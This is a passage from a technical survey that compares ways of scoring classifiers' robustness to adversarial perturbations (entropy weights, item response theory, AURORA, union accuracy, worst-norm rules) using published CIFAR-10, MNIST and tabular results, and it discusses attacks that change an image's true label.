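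| Training | Unaltered (%) | l∞ noise, PGD (%) | Distance, random directions | Steps, gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 82.3 | 0.0 | 35.2 | 2.2 |
| adversarial, with PGD | 74.2 | 5.5 | 18.1 | 3.9 |
| TRADES | 40.6 | 4.4 | 26.1 | 19.9 |
| adversarial logit pairing | 56.2 | 0.4 | 45.2 | 3.0 |

The two networks with the longest distances to the decision boundary in random directions have the lowest accuracy under attack, and one of them has no defence. A random direction rarely points to the nearest part of the boundary, so a long distance is weak evidence of robustness against an attacker who searches for that part. Including this metric in a total score would favour the networks that are least accurate under attack.

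Guo and colleagues' results don't show that the criteria also disagree on CIFAR-10. A network trained with adversarial weight perturbation, which also disturbs the network's weights during training, has 50.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 35.5% for TRADES, and has the longest boundary distance by both measures. Guo and colleagues nonetheless write that TRADES has the highest accuracy under attack but not the longest boundary distance.

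### Weights calculated from entropy

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *CMMR*, do combine several metrics, and they let the data set the weights. Entropy here measures how evenly a metric's values are spread over the test settings. For each metric j, they divide its value at each of m attack sizes by the sum of its values, which gives shares f₁ⱼ to fₘⱼ. The entropy and the weight are

Hⱼ = −(1/ln m) · Σ fᵢⱼ · ln fᵢⱼ

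wⱼ = (1 − Hⱼ) / Σ (1 − Hₖ), summed over all the metrics k

Here is an invented example with three metrics and four attack sizes:

| Metric | Shares at the four sizes | Entropy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.19 |
| C | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

A metric that stays the same across attack sizes gets no weight, and the one that changes most gets nearly all the weight. Liu and colleagues justify this by saying that a metric with similar values for all networks can't help to rank them. That is true, but their calculation uses the spread across attack sizes, not across networks. A metric could change greatly with attack size and still be the same for every network.

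They applied the method to accuracy and four measures of how much the attack had changed the pictures. Accuracy got a weight of 0.49, the four measures got 0.43 in total, and a constant the researchers chose makes up the remaining 0.08. Three of the four measures are nearly the same. Mean squared error averages the squared changes, peak signal-to-noise ratio is calculated from mean squared error, and the third is the average l2 distance. These three have a combined weight of 0.31, so the l2 size of the changes enters the score three times.

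*CMMR* aims to reduce the differences that arise when researchers test with different attacks, but its experiments use only four gradient attacks, all with l∞ noise. The final score is the unweighted average over these four attacks. As a check, Liu and colleagues report correlations of 0.95 to 0.99 between the final score and the score for each attack. This is weak evidence that the final score measures robustness, because an average of four similar quantities will nearly always correlate strongly with each of them.

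Entropy weights would be even riskier for combining different attack families. If someone calculated them from the spread of accuracy across networks, an attack that left every network with 2% accuracy would get a weight of zero, although it is the most dangerous on the list. If gradient masking made an attack fail on a few networks, that attack would get a large weight, because those networks would seem far more robust than the rest.

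### One ability for every attack

Sun, Chen and colleagues, in *CANARY*, take their method from educational testing. They measured 15 networks under 20 attacks, with a scoring framework of 26 metrics and submetrics, and used item response theory to turn the results into rankings. In this theory, a student's ability and a question's difficulty together determine the chance of a correct answer. Networks take the place of students and attacks the place of questions. A common form of the model is

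P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a · (θ − b)))

where θ is the network's ability, b is the attack's difficulty, and a is how sharply the attack separates strong networks from weak ones. With a = 1, a network of ability 1 has a 73% chance against an attack of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance against one of difficulty 2. The program estimates all these numbers together from the full set of results.

This improves on a plain average because it estimates the difficulty of each attack instead of treating all attacks as equally hard. But *CANARY* lists among the theory's assumptions that all the test items measure a single underlying trait and that expected scores rise with ability. Together, these two assumptions imply that, apart from chance, the networks rank in the same order under every attack.

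A one-ability model doesn't fit robustness to several attack families. Among Scionis and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, the top networks under l∞ and l1 each rank in the bottom half under the other norm, and no single ability can produce both orders. The model would treat such reversals as random error, and the form above would give a low value of a to any attack whose results don't fit the others. If most attacks on the list use l∞ noise, l1 noise could have little influence on the ability estimates, although it defeats most l∞-trained networks. A model with one ability per attack family would fit better, but it would no longer give a single ranking.

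### Confidence and pairs of norms

*Exploring the Adversarial Frontier* (2024) proposes adversarial hypervolume, a score that combines attack size with the network's confidence in the right answer. An attack searches for the lowest confidence it can cause at each size, and the score is based on the area under the resulting curve. Suppose two networks change their answer on a picture at size 0.5. One stays 90% confident up to that point, while the other's confidence falls steadily from 90% to 50%. Both networks have the same robustness curve for this picture, but their areas up to size 0.5 are 0.45 and 0.35.

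A network's confidence can show that it is close to failing, but scaling up the class scores raises confidence without changing any answers. A score based on confidence needs to correct for this, or it may favour overconfident networks. The area also covers only one attack family at a time, so it does not determine how to combine families.

*Adversarial Robustness Assessment* (Kotyan and Vargas, 2019) argues for testing with both l0 and l∞ attacks, because a network's robustness can differ greatly between the two. The pair covers two extremes, large changes to a few pixels and small changes to many. Because the two results aren't averaged, a weakness under either norm is easy to see. The pair may still miss weaknesses between the extremes, and it doesn't include rotations or warps.

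### How Auto-ART measured its 23.5-point drop

Reporting the worst norm also prevents a good result on one norm from hiding a bad result on another. *Auto-ART* reports the worst norm, but its abstract describes the 23.5-point drop as the gap between average and worst-case robustness. According to the results section, that gap is 11.2 points, and the 23.5-point drop is measured from accuracy under l∞ noise.

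The direction of the result fits the other evidence, but 23.5 points is not a reliable estimate of the drop's size. The paper lists five attack sizes for l∞, five for l2 and four for l1, but doesn't specify which ones it compares when it reports the drop. It used only one l1 attack, at sizes no greater than 10. When Scionis and colleagues tested Gowal and colleagues' l∞-trained network with AutoAttack, the equivalent drop was 57 points, with l1 noise of size 12. Auto-ART's smaller drop probably reflects weaker or smaller l1 attacks.

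*Auto-ART* also defines a weighted Security Score:

0.4 · accuracy + 0.4 · (1 − mean attack success rate) + 0.2 · certified accuracy

If "accuracy" means accuracy on unaltered pictures, and every wrong answer under attack counts as a success for the attacker, RobustBench's ordinarily trained network scores 0.4 × 94.78 = 37.9. Its small certified network scores 0.4 × 44.73 + 0.4 × 32.64 + 0.2 × 32.24 = 37.4. The ordinary network scores slightly higher, although it gets every attacked picture wrong.

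### AURORA and implausible attacks

Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, apply a combined score to tables of data instead of pictures. Their tool, AURORA, gives each model a score from 0 to 100:

100 − (targeted success + changed answers + loss of accuracy) / 3

"Targeted success" is the percentage of attacks that produce the wrong answer the attacker wanted. "Changed answers" is the percentage of answers that an attack changes. "Loss of accuracy" is the fall in accuracy as a percentage of the original accuracy. Scores from 61 to 80 count as "robust" and scores of 20 or less as "not robust".

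AURORA discounts the first two terms if the attacked data are implausible. For example, a network connection can use only one protocol, but an attack designed for pictures may set several at once or give one a value in the thousands. AURORA measures how far the attack has moved the data and compares this distance with a threshold. Changes within the threshold count in full, those at twice the threshold count for 10%, and larger ones count for even less.

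Silva and colleagues tested a decision-tree model that detects network intrusions, using 1,000 connections. They calculated two scores for each set of attacks, a standard one that averages over the attacks and a pessimistic one that takes the most effective attack for each of the three terms:

| Attacks | Standard score | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|
| suited to tabular data | 65 | 13 |
| original versions, designed for other data | 83 | 73 |

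The standard score of 65 is partly due to one of the four suitable attacks, which estimates gradients by querying the model and failed to change a single answer. Leaving it out would lower the standard score to the low or mid 50s, which is "moderately robust" in AURORA's terms. The pessimistic score would stay at 13, because it is based on a maximum, which an attack that never succeeds doesn't affect.

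Two of the three terms also overlap. The most effective attack on this model changed 89.2% of the answers and reduced accuracy by 88.6%. These two percentages will be similar for any model that is almost always right before the attack, so they act as one criterion with two-thirds of the weight.

The scores in the second row are high because of the discount. One unsuitable attack changed 81.8% of the answers, but AURORA reduced this to 0.12% because the attacked data were so implausible. It doesn't discount the loss of accuracy, which was 81.1%, and the pessimistic score comes to

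100 − (0.14 + 0.12 + 81.07) / 3 = 72.9

Silva and colleagues warn that this is not a valid assessment of the model, because the attacks were inappropriate. If the discount brings the first two terms close to zero, the loss of accuracy can lower the score by at most 33.3 points, so any model scores about 67 or more and counts as "robust". It would be safer to give no score when all the attacks in a test produce impossible data.

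## The same networks ranked by different rules

Published scores are hard to compare because benchmarks differ in their networks and attacks as well as in their rules. Scionis and colleagues provide data for a cleaner test, since they measured 20 CIFAR-10 networks with the same attacks, using 1,000 pictures for each norm. The next table has the accuracies (%) of five of these networks at the usual sizes, under the strongest set of attacks. The last four columns apply four rules to the same three accuracies, with each network's rank among the five in brackets:

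| Network | Trained on | l1 | l2 | l∞ | Average | Worst norm | Relative average | Relative worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | l∞ | 7.8 | 62.7 | 66.7 | 45.7 (4) | 7.8 (5) | 64.9 (5) | 15.1 (5) |
| C8 | l1 | 51.7 | 62.2 | 35.7 | 49.9 (2) | 35.7 (3) | 77.8 (2) | 52.6 (3) |
| C9 | l1, l2 and l∞ | 40.3 | 58.9 | 36.0 | 45.1 (5) | 36.0 (2) | 69.1 (4) | 53.0 (2) |
| C11 | l2 | 43.6 | 77.1 | 44.0 | 54.9 (1) | 43.6 (1) | 83.0 (1) | 64.8 (1) |
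| C19 | l∞ | 10.4 | 70.3 | 67.8 | 49.5 (3) | 10.4 (4) | 70.4 (3) | 20.1 (4) |

The relative scores divide each accuracy by the best that any of the 20 networks reached in that norm, which was 51.7% under l1, 77.1% under l2 and 67.9% under l∞. They work like MultiRobustBench's average and worst-case CR, but with the best network in the pool as the reference instead of a specialist trained for the purpose. For C6, the relative average is

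(7.8/51.7 + 62.7/77.1 + 66.7/67.9) / 3 = (0.151 + 0.813 + 0.982) / 3 = 64.9%

C9 ranks last by plain average but second by worst norm. C6 beats it on the plain average, 45.7 to 45.1, but loses to it under the other three rules. C6 scores 31 points higher than C9 under l∞ noise and 32 points lower under l1 noise. These differences nearly cancel in the average, so C6's four-point lead under l2 noise puts it ahead. The worst-norm rule compares only each network's lowest score, which is 7.8% for C6 and 36.0% for C9.

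The winner is the same under all four rules. C11 would also win among all 20 networks, although it was trained only on l2 noise. Leaving out a norm changes the winner. RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 networks under l2 and l∞ but not l1. With only l2 and l∞, C19 beats C11 by 69% to 61% on average and 67.8% to 44.0% in the worse norm.

The five networks differ in architecture, training method and data, so C11's lead isn't good evidence that l2 training works better than joint training. Croce and Hein made a fairer comparison by training one large architecture, WideResNet-28-10, in different ways. Training on l2 noise alone gave an average of 47.6% and a union accuracy of 31.3%. "Max" training gave 54.6% and 47.4%, and E-AT gave 56.3% and 46.4%. These two joint methods were clearly better than l2 training by both measures, and which of them ranked first again depended on the rule.

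Some of the ranks in the table also depend on very few pictures. With 1,000 pictures, an accuracy near 45% has a margin of error of about three points. C6's lead over C9 on the plain average comes from 20 more correct answers out of 3,000, and C9's lead over C8 in the worst norm comes from three pictures. C11's lead of almost eight points in the worst norm is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Union accuracy is never above the worst norm

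The table has no column for union accuracy, because the three separate accuracies don't determine it. They do limit it. Let r(i, j) be 1 if picture i withstands attack family j, and 0 if it doesn't. With n pictures, the accuracy under family j and the union accuracy are

Aⱼ = (1/n) · Σᵢ r(i, j)

U = (1/n) · Σᵢ minⱼ r(i, j)

For any picture, the minimum over all families is at most the value for any single family. Averaging over the pictures gives U ≤ Aⱼ for every family, including the one with the lowest accuracy. The lowest of several numbers is also never higher than their mean, so with k families

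U ≤ min Aⱼ ≤ (A₁ + … + Aₖ) / k

The MSD network in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* has a union accuracy of 47.0%, a worst-norm accuracy of 48.0% and an average accuracy of 55.1%.

C9 comes from the same research group, but its union accuracy can be at most 36.0%, its accuracy under l∞. That is 11 points below the published 47.0%. When Croce and Hein retested the original MSD network with an l∞ size of 8/255 (0.0314), they measured 82.1% on unaltered pictures, 43.1% under l∞, 64.5% under l2, 46.5% under l1 and 41.4% for the union. Maini and colleagues had used a slightly smaller l∞ size, 0.03, but this difference lowers accuracy by less than two points if it falls at an even rate between no noise and 8/255. Most of the drop from 47.0% to 41.4% therefore probably comes from stronger attacks, as Croce and Hein concluded.

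C9 still scores seven points lower than the retested network under l∞, a gap too large for sampling error alone to explain. C9 may be a different network. Scionis and colleagues list it only as Maini and colleagues' network trained on the three norms, which could also mean one trained with "max" or "avg", so its scores are weak evidence about MSD.

### Why union accuracy needs a record for each picture

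Separate accuracies also give a lower bound on union accuracy. Let C be the accuracy on unaltered pictures. Attack family j breaks a share C − Aⱼ of the pictures that the network would otherwise get right. Union accuracy is lowest if each family breaks different pictures, so

U ≥ C − Σ (C − Aⱼ) = Σ Aⱼ − (k − 1) · C

or zero if this is negative. For the MSD network as first published, the bound is 165.3 − 2 × 81.1 = 3.1%. The separate accuracies therefore allow any union accuracy from 3.1% to 48.0%.

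Union accuracy over the three norms is usually close to the upper bound, but the gap tends to be larger when two norms are about equally harmful. Croce and Hein's large l2-trained network scored 35.9% under l∞ and 36.1% under l1, but 31.3% for the union. C11 was also trained on l2 noise and has nearly equal scores under those two norms. If its gap is similar, its union accuracy is about 39%, still above C9's upper bound.

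The upper bound is a much poorer guide for more varied attacks. Under the eight unfamiliar attacks that Croce and Hein tested, the accuracies (%) of some of their networks were:

| Training | Average | Worst single attack | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-AT | 40.4 | 30.5 | 15.9 |
| "max" | 39.7 | 32.7 | 15.3 |
| l1 only | 34.9 | 20.6 | 8.6 |
| PAT | 33.9 | 13.7 | 8.0 |
| l2 only | 29.6 | 13.2 | 4.5 |

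Union accuracy is between a third and three-fifths of the worst single-attack accuracy. The PAT and l2-trained networks are almost equally accurate under their worst attacks, but PAT's union accuracy is nearly twice as high. The l1-trained network is seven points more accurate than PAT under its worst attack, but its union accuracy is less than one point higher. "Max" has higher worst-attack accuracy than E-AT and lower union accuracy, although a difference of 0.6 points is only six pictures.

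To calculate union accuracy, researchers need to know which pictures each attack made the classifier get wrong. For 1,000 pictures and eight attacks, this is a table of 8,000 yes-or-no entries, which would be easy to publish. The distances from minimum-norm attacks would be even more useful, because anyone could use them to work out union accuracy for any combination of size limits. They would count the pictures for which every attack's distance exceeds its limit.

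### Duplicate attacks, larger sizes and better references

The rules also respond differently to changes in the test. The next table recalculates the plain average (%) after two such changes. In the third column, the list contains a second l∞ attack that breaks exactly the same pictures as the first. In the last column, the l1 size is so large that no network gets any picture right:

| Network | Original average | l∞ counted twice | l1 defeats every network |
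|---|---|---|---|
| C11 | 54.9 | 52.2 | 40.4 |
| C8 | 49.9 | 46.3 | 32.6 |
| C19 | 49.5 | 54.1 | 46.0 |
| C6 | 45.7 | 51.0 | 43.1 |
| C9 | 45.1 | 42.8 | 31.6 |

Counting l∞ twice puts C19 first and moves C8 from second place to fourth, although the attacker can do nothing new. The relative average is a little less sensitive here, since C11 stays ahead by 78.5 to 77.8, but a third copy of l∞ would put C19 first. An exact copy doesn't change the worst norm or union accuracy. A near copy can lower union accuracy, but only by the share of pictures that it alone breaks.

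Attacks that are similar but not identical can also cause this problem. Both l0 and l1 noise can concentrate large changes in a few values, so a list with both gives that kind of attack more weight. Averaged over l1, l2 and l∞, C11's DOI is slightly higher than C8's, at 66.9 against 66.4. Adding l0 puts C8 ahead, at 65.6 against 62.7. The two norms still aren't interchangeable, since C16 ranks first under l0 and eighteenth under l1.

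If the l1 attack is made large enough that every network fails against it, the average ranks the networks only by the other attacks, and C19 wins. The worst norm and union accuracy are then zero for every network, so neither can rank the networks. Relative scores become unreliable just before this point, when the reference is very low, and are undefined once it reaches zero.

A smaller increase can also change the order if two robustness curves cross. At the usual l2 size of 0.5, C19 is 11 points ahead of C9, but Scionis and colleagues found that C9 is ahead at larger sizes.

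A better reference network affects only the relative scores. The l1 reference in the first table is C8's 51.7%. Croce and Hein's fine-tuned l1 specialist, a much larger network, reached 70.2% at the same size. Using it as the l1 reference changes the relative averages as follows:

| Network | l1 reference 51.7% | l1 reference 70.2% |
|---|---|---|
| C11 | 83.0 | 75.6 |
| C8 | 77.8 | 69.0 |
| C19 | 70.4 | 68.6 |
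| C9 | 69.1 | 62.3 |
| C6 | 64.9 | 63.6 |

Updating only the l1 reference puts C6 ahead of C9 and cuts C8's lead over C19 from seven points to less than one, although the networks themselves are unchanged. Dividing by a reference gives each norm a weight of 1/reference, so the improvement in l1 specialists makes l1 count for about a quarter less. Updating the other references as well, to 81.7% for l2 and 73.71% for l∞, leaves C6 and C9 tied at 59.4. The relative worst score ranks the networks in the same order in both cases, but C11's weakest norm switches from l∞ to l1 when only the l1 reference changes.

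### Attacks that change the true label

Every rule here counts an answer as correct if it matches the label of the unaltered picture, which makes sense only if the attack leaves the true label unchanged. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) showed that attacks on MNIST often change the true label. Robust accuracy penalises a network for being too sensitive, which means changing its answer when a person would not, but rewards it for being too invariant, which means keeping its answer when the picture has come to show a different digit.

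To alter a digit, their program slightly turned and shifted training pictures of other digits, picked the one closest to the original, and made the original look more like it, within the size limit. Forty people then labelled the results. The researchers counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new one. With l∞ noise of 0.3, the usual size for MNIST, the label changed for 21 of 100 pictures. At 0.4, it changed for 37. When one of the researchers altered pictures by hand, the label changed for 26% of them at 0.3 and 88% at 0.4.

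A classifier whose labels always matched people's could have a robust accuracy of only about 79% at size 0.3, because an attacker could use those altered pictures. Tramèr and Boneh's l∞ specialist scored 91.1% at that size, so some of its score probably comes from labels that people would call wrong. Direct tests support this. On the pictures that people relabelled at 0.3, an l∞-trained network's labels never matched people's, while an undefended network's matched 33% of the time.

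Even a correct proof of robustness doesn't solve the problem, because it concerns the pictures' original labels rather than the labels people give the altered versions. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a proven accuracy of at least 87% under l∞ noise of 0.4. It gave the original label for 96 of the program's 100 altered pictures, but agreed with people on only 63%. On the handmade pictures, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

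The usual attack size on CIFAR-10 seems to cause a milder version of the problem. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) looked at the 2,629 test pictures that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack at 8/255. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions. The researchers judged 727 of them invalid because fewer than two of the four labellers gave the original label and no person gave it with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

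The researchers estimate from this that people would score about 90% on the full attacked test set. The estimate relies on only three labellers, all from the research team, and on the untested assumption that people would correctly label every picture the network got right. Still, 90% is well above the network's own 73.71%, and far above the 36% to 68% that the five networks in the first table score under l∞. Label changes at 8/255 are therefore unlikely to explain the large differences between those networks.

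Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid pictures from the benchmark, which raises their network's score to 79.49%. This would favour their network in a ranking, because it got all 727 of the removed pictures wrong. A network that got some of them right would gain less. A fairer filter would use attacks on several networks.

Larger attack sizes are more doubtful. Tramèr and colleagues cite a study in which l∞ noise of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, and MultiRobustBench's largest l∞ size, 0.1, is slightly above that. A classifier that agreed with people would lose accuracy at such sizes, while an overly invariant specialist might not, so dividing by the specialist's accuracy could make the better classifier look worse. Under the worst-attack and union rules, one attack family with an excessive size is enough to limit the score. Averaging over many attacks reduces the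 effect of the same mistake but makes it harder to notice.

Testing several kinds of attack together can help expose a perturbation size that is too large. When Tramèr and colleagues trained MNIST networks on small rotations and shifts combined with l∞ noise, high robust accuracy became harder to reach as the noise grew. These networks also agreed with people on the relabelled digits more often than networks trained on noise alone, but those trained on large noise still agreed with them less often than an undefended network did.

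A different distance measure won't remove the need for judgement. An ideal measure would always place pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as classifying the pictures perfectly, because a program that had one could label any picture by copying the label of its nearest neighbour. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends human studies when the true label of an altered picture is unclear.

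Such studies need to test whether people can still name the object rather than whether they notice the attack. In a human trial, *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) found that people were poor at detecting small perturbations but much better at detecting larger ones, and suggested that 8/255 may already be too noticeable. A limit based on whether people notice the noise would be stricter than one based on whether they can name the object, because people can often see the noise and still recognise the object.
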